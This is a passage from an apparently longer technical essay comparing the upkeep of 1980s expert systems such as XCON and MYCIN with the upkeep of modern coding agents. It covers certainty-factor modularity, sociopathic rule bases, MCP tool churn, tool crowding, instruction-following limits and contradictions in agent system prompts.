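Developers seem to be good at keeping simple facts up to date. Ghimire and Damian checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are against the actual code in 3,346 projects. They estimate that 2.2% were wrong, compared with 3.5% in the README files that people write for each other. When moving code made such a statement false, developers corrected it 61% of the time, mostly in the same commit. Rules about which parts of the code may use which others were much less accurate. Of 184 rules, 33 were already false when written, and nearly all of those stayed false. Many described a design that the team wanted but its older code did not follow.

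Some teams have to maintain the same instructions twice, because different coding agents look for different files. Shanto and colleagues found that 42.2% of the more popular repositories with instruction files had them in more than one format. They compared 386 pairs of matching sections and found that 16.1% gave different guidance. In Dawarich, an application for recording a person's location history, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md specify different programs for checking JavaScript formatting. Such a difference may be deliberate, or someone may have updated one file and forgotten the other.

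A coding agent's supplier can change which instruction files the agent reads. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md in repositories that have no CLAUDE.md with a new release on 18 September 2026. In that census, 2,549 repositories had only AGENTS.md. Anyone who used Claude Code in one of them after the update had an agent with new instructions, even though the repository had not changed.

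Developers who write their own agents often start from a framework, a library of ready-made scaffold code such as LangChain or CrewAI. The framework has its own bugs and updates. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) draws on 409 fixed bugs from five frameworks, and *When Agents Fail* (2026) draws on problems that users of seven frameworks posted online. These samples can show what kinds of bugs occur, but not how often a given agent will run into one. *Where Agent Frameworks Fall Short* (2026) found that faults involving APIs, the interfaces through which programs call each other, led to several different symptoms, which makes the faults harder to diagnose.

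Updating a scaffold doesn't always improve it. In *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026), Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 scaffold releases with the same model. Tokens per task rose by more than 70%, with no significant gain in the share of tasks solved.

### How the change rates compare with XCON's

About half of XCON's rules changed each year. The nearest equivalent for agents comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that developers had modified or removed 54.6% of MCP servers' original tools by the latest version. They don't give a yearly rate, but MCP was only 20 months old when their paper appeared. If every server had existed for all 20 months, the average would be about a third of the original tools a year. Most servers must be younger, so the true rate is probably higher and could easily match XCON's.

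| What changed | Share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| XCON's rules | About 50% | One year |
| Original tools on 515 MCP servers | 54.6% | First to latest version, at most 20 months |
| Registry entries of MCP servers with several versions | 51.1% | At most 11 months |
| GPT-5, for agents that use it | 100% | 16 months |

The registry figure's close similarity to XCON's is partly a coincidence. The registry figure excludes every server with a single version, and the 4,547 servers that changed are only 21% of the whole registry. It also covers only what a server advertises about itself, not its tools. The table has no row for instruction files because the figures above count commits, and ten commits could mean one sentence rewritten ten times or ten new sentences added.

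Replacing the model has no good equivalent in XCON's history. Digital replaced the rule language, but it chose when to do so, whereas a developer using GPT-5 has to stop using it by 11 December.

Most of XCON's changes came from Digital's own products, so its maintainers could ask a colleague what was coming. Much of the change that affects agents comes from suppliers who don't know that a particular agent exists. The owner of the ticket tool couldn't have known that one extra clause would send somebody's agent to the wrong stations.

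Suppliers also do some of the maintenance. When Digital introduced a component, its own staff had to enter the details and often write new rules. When the owner of an MCP server adds a parameter, the owner also writes its description, and the model can often use the parameter with no work from the agent's developer. An agent's parts could therefore change as fast as XCON's rules but need far fewer hours of editing. The developer would still have to find the changes that the model handled badly, which the supplier may not have announced.

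## How correct rules gave wrong answers together

An agent can get worse when an outsider changes one of its tools, but the maintainers of a rule-based system could make it worse themselves by adding a correct rule. The second problem is an interaction failure, in which parts that are each acceptable alone produce wrong results together.

Early writing on rule-based systems gave little reason to expect that correct rules would give wrong answers together. Davis and King pointed out that many of these systems kept behaving reasonably as people deleted rule after rule, whereas deleting an arbitrary procedure from a conventional program generally cripples it. They made this claim mainly for "pure" systems, whose rules affect each other only through working memory.

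MYCIN's builders began with a similar assumption, that an expert could always write a new rule without examining the others. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in their 1984 book, reports that they had to qualify it. Some experts worked better when they could see existing rules on the same subject, largely because they found it hard to decide how strong a new rule should be. If they knew that a finding was stronger evidence than one already covered by a rule and weaker than another, they could set the new rule's strength between those of the two existing rules.

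### What a certainty factor measures

The certainty factor on a MYCIN rule runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much the rule's evidence raises or lowers belief in its conclusion. In one of the chapter's examples, an expert enters a rule for recognizing *Bacteroides* bacteria from a blood culture. MYCIN prompts for a certainty on a scale of 1 to 10, the expert types 9, and the rule gets a certainty factor of 0.9.

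For evidence in favor of a hypothesis, the original definition was:

CF = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(h|e) is the probability after it. If a finding raises the probability of an infection from 20% to 60%, it halves the doubt from 80% to 40%, so the finding's certainty factor is 0.5.

When two rules supported the same conclusion with factors X and Y, MYCIN combined them as X + Y(1 − X), so factors of 0.5 and 0.4 gave 0.7. The expert chose the 0.4 when writing the rule, and MYCIN used that figure regardless of the other findings about the patient.

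Other developers copied the method. Heckerman's encyclopedia entry *The Certainty-Factor Model* (2016), which is much older than its online date, calls it the standard approach to uncertainty in rule-based systems.

### Two kinds of modularity

Heckerman and Horvitz (2013), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, a workshop paper that actually dates from 1986, argued that people had been confusing two properties. A rule base has syntactic modularity if someone can add or delete a rule without rewriting the others, and the program still runs. It has semantic modularity if the other rules also remain valid. For rules with certainty factors, they wrote the second property as a condition:

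CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, ∅)

H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence in the rule, e is any other information the program already has, and ∅ means it has none. The certainty factor has to be the same with e as with ∅. MYCIN stored only one number per rule, so it implicitly relied on this always being true.

Their example of how easily it fails involves three urns. One contains half white balls and half black, one only white, and one only black. Someone has one of the three urns, each equally likely, and draws balls from it without looking inside, putting each one back before the next draw. The table gives the probability of each urn after different draws.

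| Drawn so far | Mixed urn | White urn | Black urn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| One black | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| One white | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| One white, then one black | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A black ball on its own leaves the probability that the urn is mixed at one third, so the rule "IF the ball is black THEN the urn is mixed" should have a certainty factor of 0. But if a white ball was drawn first, the black urn is already ruled out and a black ball proves the urn is mixed, so the same rule should have a certainty factor of 1.

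By symmetry, a rule for white balls also has a factor of 0 on its own. If a program with these two rules is given one ball of each color, it computes 0 + 0 × (1 − 0) = 0 and leaves its belief in the mixed urn unchanged, although the urn must now be the mixed one. Raising the factor for black to 0.5 would cause a different error. If each black ball counted as new evidence, ten in a row would raise the combined factor for the mixed urn to 0.999, when the urn is almost certainly the black one.

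A knowledge engineer could solve this with a third rule: IF both colors have appeared, THEN the urn is mixed, with a factor of 1. MYCIN's builders did much the same, putting dependent pieces of evidence into a single rule where possible. But the engineer has to look at the other rules to know which pieces depend on each other. Ten findings make 45 pairs, not counting groups of three.

According to Heckerman and Horvitz, when several pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis, the condition holds only if they are independent of each other both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. This is possible when the balls are drawn from one of two urns. If the first urn is one third white and the second two thirds white, each white ball halves the odds on the first, whatever was drawn before. The requirement fails if there are three urns, one all white, one all black and one mixed, and the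 hypothesis is that the balls come from the mixed one. If that hypothesis is false, the chance of drawing a black ball starts at one half and falls to zero once a white ball has appeared. Practically any problem with more than two competing answers has this difficulty, and MYCIN had 120 possible identities for an organism.

The condition also tends to fail when one piece of evidence supports two hypotheses. In a story that Heckerman and Horvitz borrow, a neighbor phones Mr. Holmes to say that his burglar alarm is ringing. An earthquake set it off last time, and as Holmes drives home, the radio reports another one. The alarm was good evidence of a burglary until he heard the news, and much weaker evidence afterward, so no fixed number is right for "IF alarm THEN burglary".

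Purely logical rules don't have these problems. If two lines are parallel, they don't intersect, and adding a rule to the rule base can't make that less true unless the new rule contradicts it. But a conclusion that is only probable can always become more or less probable with new evidence.

The exemption is narrower than it sounds, because many rules in expert systems were instructions rather than statements of fact. The boiler system's advice to top up the water had no certainty factor, but became bad advice once the system had a rule for leaking boilers. Davis and King also describe systems with ordered rules, in which a rule may be right only because the rules above it have already failed to apply. This condition isn't written in the rule, so moving the rule can make it wrong even if its text stays the same.

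Heckerman and Horvitz suggested replacing rules with influence diagrams, in which arrows show what depends directly on what. If Holmes remembers that it is April 1 and that his neighbor may want revenge for last year's prank, he adds "April Fools" with one arrow to "phone call" and has to reconsider only the probabilities for the phone call. This is a weaker kind of modularity, but the diagram shows the maintainer where to look. An influence diagram can require many more numbers than rules do, since each arrow leading into an item generally doubles the number of probabilities needed for it. Heckerman and Shortliffe later concluded in a review, *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, that a closely related kind of diagram overcame many of the limitations of certainty factors, which Shortliffe had helped to invent.

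### Faults in the arithmetic

Some of MYCIN's problems were easier to fix because they came from the formulas. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the 1984 book, gives an example in which eight or nine rules with factors between 0.4 and 0.8 support a hypothesis, and their combined support is about 0.999. Until about 1977, MYCIN combined the evidence for and against a hypothesis separately, then subtracted the second total from the first. A single contrary rule with a factor of 0.8 therefore reduced the result to 0.199, just below the 0.2 threshold under which MYCIN disregarded a conclusion. The builders report that such cases occasionally led to wrong inferences. They changed the formula so that the same evidence gave about 0.99.

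MYCIN's rule format encouraged experts to split a rule of the form "IF A or B or C THEN D" into three. If an expert would give the whole rule a certainty factor of 0.4 and gives each of the three the same factor, D gets 0.78 instead of 0.4 for a patient with all three findings. Weak evidence also accumulated quickly, with ten rules at 0.1 combining to 0.65. MYCIN's builders knew about both effects but did not think they did much harm in diagnosing infections, and left them alone.

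The way MYCIN combined certainty factors also didn't match their definition. *Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz and Heckerman, 2014), another paper from the mid-1980s, gives an example in which evidence is 99 times as likely if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the hypothesis starts at 1%, the evidence raises it to 50%, which is a certainty factor of about 0.5. If other evidence has already raised it to 50%, the same evidence raises it to 99%, which is a factor of 0.98. So the original definition breaks the modularity condition even when the pieces of evidence are independent.

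*Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* proposed basing the certainty factor on the ratio itself, which is 99 here. This removes the inconsistency but does not help with the three urns, where the ratio depends on what is already known.

Horvitz and Heckerman found the same confusion in INTERNIST-1, a large system for diagnosis in internal medicine. They thought the modularity assumption was tempting because it made rules easier to collect, explain and maintain.

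### Debugging one patient at a time

When MYCIN reached a wrong conclusion, someone had to find the rule responsible. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a program designed to let a physician do this without a programmer.

In his demonstration, MYCIN concluded that a patient's blood infection might come from *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas*. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and named two other bacteria that should have appeared. TEIRESIAS displayed Rule 184, which had suggested *Pseudomonas* with a factor of 0.3. One of the rule's conditions was that MYCIN did not know the organism's broader category. The expert replied that MYCIN should have been able to work out the category. TEIRESIAS then displayed two rules that might have done so and marked the condition that had failed in each. The expert judged both rules correct, so a rule had to be missing. He typed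 one in with a factor of 0.8.

TEIRESIAS compared the new rule, Rule 383, with existing rules on the subject. Those rules usually included a condition for where the organism had entered the body, so TEIRESIAS offered to add one. It then reran the consultation with the same answers about the patient, and all three errors disappeared. Rule 184 no longer applied because MYCIN had now determined the category, and another rule that needed the category supplied both missing bacteria.

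Adding the new rule had therefore changed what two other rules did, without anyone editing them. Both changes were improvements, but TEIRESIAS tested them on only one patient. Davis acknowledged that he had created the fault by deleting a single rule, which made it likely that a single rule would repair it. He also wrote that he had considered the effect of a new rule on the rest of the rule base "only briefly".

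MYCIN's developers were more careful in their normal work. They kept a library of old cases, ran many of them overnight after a change, and recorded any differences in the advice, a practice now called regression testing. The project's infectious-disease specialists never routinely used all of TEIRESIAS.

### Sociopathic knowledge bases

In *Sociopathic Knowledge Bases*, Wilkins and Ma (1989) argued that correcting one error at a time could fail even when the maintainer checked other cases. They called a knowledge base sociopathic if every rule was judged good on its own, yet some subset of the rules performed better than the whole set, regardless of computing power.

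A good rule in this sense can be wrong quite often. One of Wilkins and Ma's rules suggests the bacterium *Klebsiella*, with a factor of 0.77, if the patient has had surgery and has a certain type of infection. In 104 past cases, 18 patients met the conditions, and 8 of them did not have *Klebsiella*. Narrowing "surgery" to "neurosurgery" reduces the wrong cases to two, but it also raises the factor to 0.92, which makes the wrong suggestion harder for other rules to outweigh in those two cases. Wilkins and Ma thought it was often a mistake to change a rule just because it had contributed to a wrong diagnosis, since a rule with a factor of 0.77 is expected to be wrong sometimes.

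The main example has ten cases and six rules. The cases can be thought of as patients, five with a disease and five without. Rules 1, 2 and 3 count toward the disease, with factors of 0.33, 0.75 and 0.33. Rules 4, 5 and 6 count against it, with factors of −0.33, −0.75 and −0.33. Each factor accurately reflects how often the rule's conditions held among the ten patients. The program adds the factors of the rules that apply to a patient and diagnoses the disease if the total is above zero.

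It gets eight patients right. It misses the disease in one patient, who can be called Ann, and wrongly diagnoses it in another, Bob.

A maintainer who works on one error at a time might start with Ann. Rules 4 and 5 wrongly counted against the disease in her case. Deleting rule 4 would cause a new error in a healthy patient, Carl, so the maintainer deletes rule 5 instead. This corrects Ann's diagnosis but not Bob's. Whichever rule the maintainer deletes next, at least one diagnosis will be wrong.

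Wilkins and Ma's method first scores every rule that contributed to Ann's or Bob's misdiagnosis, treating the two cases together. The scoring penalizes false alarms more than missed diagnoses and also counts wrong evidence in cases that were diagnosed correctly. Rule 1 gets the worst score, and deleting it corrects Bob's diagnosis. Deleting rule 4 then corrects Ann's. With rule 1 gone, that deletion no longer causes an error for Carl. The remaining four rules diagnose all ten patients correctly.

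So the solution included a deletion that the first maintainer had considered and rejected. A regression test on all ten patients wouldn't have helped, because checking the other patients had led the maintainer to reject the deletion. An automatic consistency checker wouldn't have helped either, because none of the six rules contradicts another.

The first maintainer was also unlucky to start with Ann. Wilkins and Ma point out that the order in which a maintainer finds errors affects which rules survive. In their early experiments with this style of debugging, correcting one case often led to wrong diagnoses in others, and the process rarely settled on an acceptable set of rules.

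### Why finding the best subset is hard

A computer could try all 64 subsets of six rules, but 370 rules have more than 10 to the power of 111 subsets, far too many to try. Wilkins and Ma proved that finding the subset with the fewest errors is NP-hard, so a method guaranteed to do it quickly would also quickly solve a large class of notoriously difficult problems.

The proof starts from one of those problems, satisfiability. The input is a list of clauses such as "A or not B" and "B or C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for A, B and C makes every clause true. Wilkins and Ma turn each variable into a rule, where keeping the rule stands for true and deleting it stands for false. They turn each clause into a case, scored so that the program gets it right if at least one part of the clause is true. For "A or not B", this means keeping rule A or deleting rule B. A set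 of rules that gets every case right then exists only if some choice makes every clause true, so a fast way to find the best rules would also be a fast way to solve satisfiability.

The proof depends on the freedom to choose how evidence combines in each case. In "A or not B", deleting rule B counts as positive support for the right diagnosis, whereas in MYCIN a deleted rule contributed nothing. The theorem therefore covers a more general problem than deciding which MYCIN rules to delete, although there is no obvious reason to think MYCIN's version is easy. The theorem also concerns finding the best subset of rules, and a maintainer may be satisfied with one that is better than the current set.

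### The test on 112 cases

Wilkins and Ma tested their method on 112 solved cases from Stanford's hospital, using a version of MYCIN's rule base with about 370 rules. The method removed 21 rules in eight rounds, and the number of correct diagnoses rose from 73 to 80 (65% to 71%).

| Disease | Cases | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary brain tumor | 16 | 3 | 10 |
| Fungal meningitis | 8 | 3 | 4 |
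| Migraine | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 16 | 14 | 12 |
| Six other diseases | 62 | 47 | 47 |
| All | 112 | 73 | 80 |

The improvement on brain tumor cases equals the whole net gain. Results for bacterial meningitis, which can kill quickly without treatment, became slightly worse. The scoring may be part of the reason. Wilkins and Ma write that in medicine, missing a disease is often more damaging than a false alarm, but in their experiments they penalized rules that contributed to false alarms ten times as heavily.

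The larger problem is that Wilkins and Ma chose the deletions and measured the improvement on the same 112 cases. The method undoes any deletion that increases the number of errors, so the final score could hardly have been worse than the first. Some of the 21 rules may have been useful for patients outside the collection. Wilkins and Ma knew this, and planned to repeat the test with 70% of the cases for choosing deletions and 30% for checking them. Until someone does that, the seven extra diagnoses show only that the smaller set did better on these patients, not that it would do better on new ones.

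The paper also claims that almost all rule bases with uncertain rules are sociopathic. Its theorem is about how hard it is to find the best subset of rules, not how common the problem is, and MYCIN was the only real system tested. The claim is still fairly plausible, because a few hundred imperfect rules have so many subsets that it would be surprising if none did better than the full set on a given set of cases.

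### How far the formal results reach

MYCIN performed well even if nearly all of its rules broke the modularity condition. In its final evaluation, specialists from outside Stanford disagreed with MYCIN's recommendations no more often than with those of Stanford's experts. *Major Lessons from This Work* gives part of the explanation. MYCIN only had to identify a group of organisms that a physician should treat for, not the single most likely one, and a rough ranking was good enough for that. The builders also found that the exact certainty factors mattered little, so an expert didn't have to worry about whether a rule deserved 0.7 or 0.8.

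The factors could also reflect the danger of an infection, not only its probability. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* describes a rule that gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas* in burn patients because the infection is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics. A factor could therefore be wrong as a measure of the change in probability and still lead to the right treatment.

MYCIN's builders deliberately broke the independence assumption. They wrote overlapping rules so that the system could still reach a conclusion when a test result was missing, but when all the results were available, it could count the same information twice. To compensate, they adjusted the factors on related rules by hand, which again meant looking at several rules at once.

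Heckerman and Horvitz's argument doesn't apply to systems without uncertain rules. For example, every rule in SACON, an engineering adviser built on MYCIN's software, had a certainty factor of 1. XCON's rules mostly specified the next step in configuring a computer, so its difficulties need a different explanation, such as exceptions that had piled up over the years.

Wilkins and Ma also assumed that the maintainer could delete rules but not alter them, and their results depend on this. They calculated every certainty factor from past cases and treated it as fixed. Knowledge engineers in the 1980s commonly adjusted the factors until the system gave the right answers, and Wilkins and Ma concede that their own case-by-case debugging might have worked if they had allowed this. A maintainer could also have replaced two interacting rules with one that covered both conditions. These options make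 a maintainer less likely to run out of ways to fix wrong answers, although a factor adjusted to suit old cases may be wrong for new ones.

The results suggest a minimum for k, the number of other parts to check with each edit in the upkeep formula. Anyone who adds an uncertain rule should at least check the other rules for the same conclusion. TEIRESIAS grouped MYCIN's rules by what they concluded, and the largest group Davis reports had 35 rules, out of a few hundred. A person can read 35 rules, but that would not have been enough to catch the effect of Rule 383, about an organism's category, on the result of Rule 184, about its identity.

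Whether k grows with the rule base depends on what the new rules cover. In 1975 MYCIN had 200 rules, all about blood infections. It eventually had about 500, and most of the new ones were about meningitis. Another 300 rules on blood infections would have made the existing groups much larger. The meningitis rules should have affected those groups less, although some bacteria cause both diseases.

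## How tools and instructions interfere with one another in an agent

Adding a sound tool or a sensible instruction to an agent can make it worse at something else, even though the agent has no certainty factors to combine. This happens in three main ways.

Tool descriptions take up space in the context window. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (November 2025) describes an agent connected to GitHub, Slack and three other common services, whose 58 tool descriptions take up about 55,000 tokens before the user types anything. The 11 Slack tools account for 21,000 of these, or almost 2,000 each, whereas the 1,150 tools that Devarajan and colleagues tested averaged about 80. The number of tools is therefore a poor predictor of how many tokens their descriptions use. *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution* (2026) points out that the user's request,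 the model's reasoning and the tools' results have to fit into the same window.

A model can also confuse similar tools. Anthropic mentions a pair called notification-send-user and notification-send-channel. Even if both descriptions are accurate, an agent that has both tools might choose the wrong one and post a private message to a whole team.

Finally, instructions can contradict one another. *Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) describes a case in the system prompt of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a developer puts ahead of the user's request. One part of the prompt told the model to "ALWAYS use" TodoWrite, a to-do list tool, but the instructions for committing code told it never to use TodoWrite, so the model had to disobey one of them whenever it committed code.

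### More tools to choose from

Agents usually do worse with more tools. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers and reports that earlier benchmarks generally found more failures as the set of tools grew larger and more varied. Estimates of the effect differ enormously. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) and *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) measured whether a model picked the right tool. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) and *ToolBottleneckBench* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) scored whole tasks. *TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) did both.

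| Source | Measure | Fewer tools | More tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* | Right tool chosen | 92.4% with 15 | 78.2% with 640 |
| *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* | Right tool chosen, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.1% with shorter lists of varying length | 87.1% with 5 every time |
| Kher and colleagues | Right tool chosen, GPT-5.4 | 61.9% with 5 | 57.2% with 128 |
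| Kher and colleagues | Tasks completed, GPT-5.4 | 58.3% with about 30 | 58.2% with 128 |
| *GuardianAgentBench* | Task score, Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.2 with 1 | 62.3 with 7 |
| Xu and colleagues | Tasks completed, average of 21 setups | Baseline with 8 | 12.3 points lower with 128 |

The 16-point drop between one tool and seven in *GuardianAgentBench* is far too steep to come from crowding alone, so the seven-tool scenarios were presumably harder in other ways. Claude Opus 4.5's score fell even further, from 82.3 to 51.2, as the number of turns rose from one to seven.

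In Kher and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 chose better from a short list of tools but didn't complete more tasks with one. The length of the short list may partly explain this, since it had five tools in one test and about 30 in the other. Mistakes were also handled differently. To measure choices, Kher and colleagues replaced each wrong call with the right one before the next step, so every mistake counted. When the agent ran on its own, it could notice a wrong call and try another tool.

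Xu and colleagues ran the cleanest experiment, because they changed the number of visible tools and kept the task the same. In one task, the agent must decide whether to escalate an overdue case. It needs the same six tools each time, but the scaffold shows it either 8 or 128. The extra tools are near-copies that differ from a needed one only in workspace, region or collection, and the system prompt explains how to tell which ones apply. Success fell by 12.3 points on average, even though the scaffold removed the surplus tools after the first correct call. Without that removal, it fell by 17.5 points.

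Most of the loss came from the scaffold's limit of 1,024 tokens per response, which for some models also had to cover their reasoning. The limit cut off 1.6% of runs with 8 tools and 13.6% with 128, presumably because the models spent longer considering their options. In the six worst-affected setups, raising the limit to 16,384 tokens reduced the loss from 43.7 points to 2.7. In the eight setups that never reached the limit, success changed by no more than 2.8 points.

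The limit was more than enough for 8 tools, and nothing was wrong with the other 120, so this was an interaction failure between a setting and a list of tools. It would also be easy to misdiagnose. If the scaffold cuts an agent off before its first call, the agent hasn't chosen a tool, so a grader that checks the steps in order will record a failure to select the right one.

The experiment is weaker evidence about confusion between tools, since the models had instructions for telling them apart. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) identifies similarity as the main reason models get worse at choosing among skills, which are packaged instructions for particular jobs. This fits the results of Kher and colleagues, who deliberately made their 128 tools easy to confuse and found that GPT-5.4 picked the right one only 57% of the time.

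### Showing the model less

Anthropic's tool search works much like the lookup tools in Devarajan and colleagues' scaffold. The model starts with only a search tool, which takes up about 500 tokens, and the scaffold loads full descriptions of three to five tools when the model searches. In Anthropic's example, this reduces the context used from about 77,000 tokens to 8,700.

In Anthropic's internal tests, tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4, and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5. The stronger model had less trouble with the full list of tools, so it gained less, and the gain may be smaller still for models released since. Anthropic doesn't say how many tools these tests used, and it expects less benefit for agents with fewer than ten tools.

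Cost may be the more lasting reason to use tool search. In *ComplexMCP*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave agents more than 300 tools, with descriptions totaling about 30,000 tokens. Their scaffold sent all the descriptions at every step, so a task with 11 tool calls used about 360,000 tokens on the system prompt alone. Even if the supplier charges a tenth of the normal price for repeated text, as Li and colleagues assume, those tokens cost as much as 63,000 at full price. According to *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, the descriptions of 752 or more of Alibaba Cloud's tools don't fit into the model's context window.

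A search for relevant tools can also leave out the right one. On API-Bank, an older and fairly easy benchmark, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 82.4% of the time when Kher and colleagues showed it every tool, but only 72.7% of the time when they showed it the five whose descriptions best matched the conversation. Their own method, which also uses data on which tools agents called next in earlier successful runs, reached 88.3%, but a new agent has no such runs to learn from.

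Anthropic's search matches words in tool names and descriptions, so the model may never find a tool whose description reads only "Execute order query". Adding a tool with a better-matching description might also push an existing, unedited tool out of the search results.

Tool results can fill the context window too. Anthropic gives the example of asking which team members exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, the model requests the expenses of 20 people, receives more than 2,000 items and has to add them up itself. With Anthropic's "programmatic tool calling", the model writes a short program that makes the same requests, adds up the expenses and returns only the names of the two or three people over budget. On complex research tasks, this reduced average use from 43,588 tokens to 27,297. Accuracy rose from 25.6% to 28.5% on one test and from 46.5% to 51.2% on another.

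But the program, like a rule in an expert system, does only what it was written to do. If one person's expenses were in yen, a program that simply added up the amounts would give a wrong total, an error that a model reading the items might catch. Anthropic itself considers the method less useful when the model should reason about the intermediate results.

Xu and colleagues' experiments support the general approach. The repairs that helped either changed which tools the model received or had a program make the tool calls instead of the model. Adding advice to the system prompt did not help.

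### Rewriting a tool's description

A developer can also try to improve the descriptions. Hasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Tool Descriptions Are Smelly!*, had three models assess 856 tools on 103 MCP servers, and found at least one defect in 97.1% of the descriptions. For example, the entire description of PayPal's official tool for creating invoices was "Creates PayPal Invoice Link." Of all the descriptions, 56% did not make the tool's purpose clear, and almost 90% left out its limitations. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) also found that such defects were widespread in a collection of more than 10,000 servers.

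The 97.1% figure reflects a very demanding standard. A description had to include good examples to pass, but Hasan and colleagues later found that leaving out the examples made no significant difference to how well agents performed.

Some of the other defects matter more. A Yahoo Finance tool's description called for either a period or "start and end", but didn't include the exact names of those parameters or a date format. Hasan and colleagues describe how an agent asked about prices last March may fall back on the period and download several years of data.

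To see what better descriptions would achieve, they had a model rewrite those in a benchmark of 231 tasks.

| Model | Tasks solved, old descriptions | Tasks solved, new | Steps per task, old | Steps per task, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.2% | 29.4% | 5.2 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 19.9% | 26.0% | 7.8 | 14.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 24.7% | 25.3% | 7.3 | 14.8 |
| Qwen3-Next | 15.6% | 21.2% | 9.5 | 7.0 |

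The median gain was 5.85 points, and the median increase in steps was 67%. Results varied greatly by subject. Qwen3-Coder's success rate on finance tasks rose from 40% to 72.5%, while GLM-4.5's on web searches fell from 27% to 18%. The new descriptions made results worse in four of 24 combinations of model and subject.

The new descriptions may not account for all the extra steps. The old figures for the first three models come from an earlier study, and Hasan and colleagues had to use a different web-search tool from the one used there. They ran both the old and new descriptions only on Qwen3-Next, which took fewer steps with the new ones. But they gave it a shortened form of the new descriptions, so the comparison doesn't show whether length caused the extra steps in the other models. All four models are well behind current ones.

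Improving one tool's description can also make an agent use other tools less. Faghih, Wang and colleagues found in *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* that some edits to a tool's description drastically increased how often models chose it over competing tools. Anyone who rewrites a description therefore has to check the competing tools too. Heckerman and Horvitz found the same difficulty with rules in expert systems.

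### Many instructions at once

Agents can also fail simply because they have many instructions to follow. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, given one instruction at a time, followed it in 62% to 100% of cases, depending on which of 15 types it was. If it followed each of ten instructions of average difficulty as reliably as when given that instruction alone, and failures were independent, it would get all ten right in only about a third of its answers. Instructions interfere with one another when the success rate for each one falls as the list gets longer, which this calculation assumes does not happen.

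Several experiments have found such a fall. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews some of them, including IFScale, a 2025 benchmark by Jaroslawicz and colleagues. In IFScale, a model writes a business report that must include every word on a list of 10 to 500. With 500 words, the best of 20 models included 68% of them. Some reasoning models were almost perfect until the list reached a certain length and then deteriorated quickly, while other models declined steadily. With 150–200 words, models were noticeably more likely to miss the later ones.

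Newer models would probably do better than the models tested in IFScale, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But including a word is easier than most things developers ask of an agent. Kutomanov also describes a test with instructions from real agent applications, in which the best model fully followed fewer than 30% of them.

Counting only perfect answers can make the problem look worse than it is. In a 2026 experiment that Kutomanov attributes to Eliav, practically every answer from each of five models broke at least one rule once there were 80 rules. But even a model that followed each rule 95% of the time would break at least one of the 80 in more than 98% of its answers, and whether that matters depends on which rules it breaks.

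Kutomanov's own experiment separates the number of instructions from their difficulty. Each instruction is to replace one word with another in a meaningless text, so the instructions are equally simple and can't conflict. GPT-4o mini, an old and small model, could handle 37 or 38 instructions with 95% of the replacements correct.

A regression test can also easily miss these failures if another model does the grading. In one study that Kutomanov cites, a program that checked whether answers met all ten instructions passed 21% of them, while a model acting as judge passed 66%.

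### Contradictions in system prompts

In February 2026, Claude Code's system prompt was 1,490 lines long. Mason divided it into 56 blocks and labeled 21 places where blocks interfered with one another. Four were direct contradictions about TodoWrite. Another 13 were overlaps, such as the requirement to read a file before editing it, which appeared in three places with slightly different wording. The three versions were consistent, but a later editor might change one and miss the others.

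The overlaps may also have helped. Kutomanov cites a 2026 experiment in which repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to 90–100%. Duplicating an instruction can therefore help the model follow it, even though it makes the prompt more work to maintain.

Mason's method shows that checking a long prompt can be manageable. Comparing every block with every other for five kinds of conflict would have taken about 15,680 checks, but filtering by subject and type left only 100–200 pairs worth examining. Mason estimates that a simple program could have found 20 of the 21 problems without a language model. Such a program would be similar to the automatic search for contradictory rules that Davis and King described, except that someone first has to label what each block is about and whether it requires or forbids something.

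Mason also asked language models to read the prompts of three coding agents and note anything interesting. They produced 152 findings, but Mason kept no record of checking them one by one, so the total means little. One that he followed up concerns Google's Gemini CLI, which has a tool for saving a user's preferences and a separate procedure for summarizing the conversation when the context window fills up. Both work as designed, but the summary has a fixed set of fields with none for saved preferences, so according to Mason, the agent loses them. Google fixed another fault in the summarizing procedure in January 2026 but did not add the missing field.

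Mason analyzed the text of the prompts without running the agents, so it is unclear how often users encounter these problems. Anthropic reorganized Claude Code's prompt into sections a few versions later.

### Instruction files in repositories

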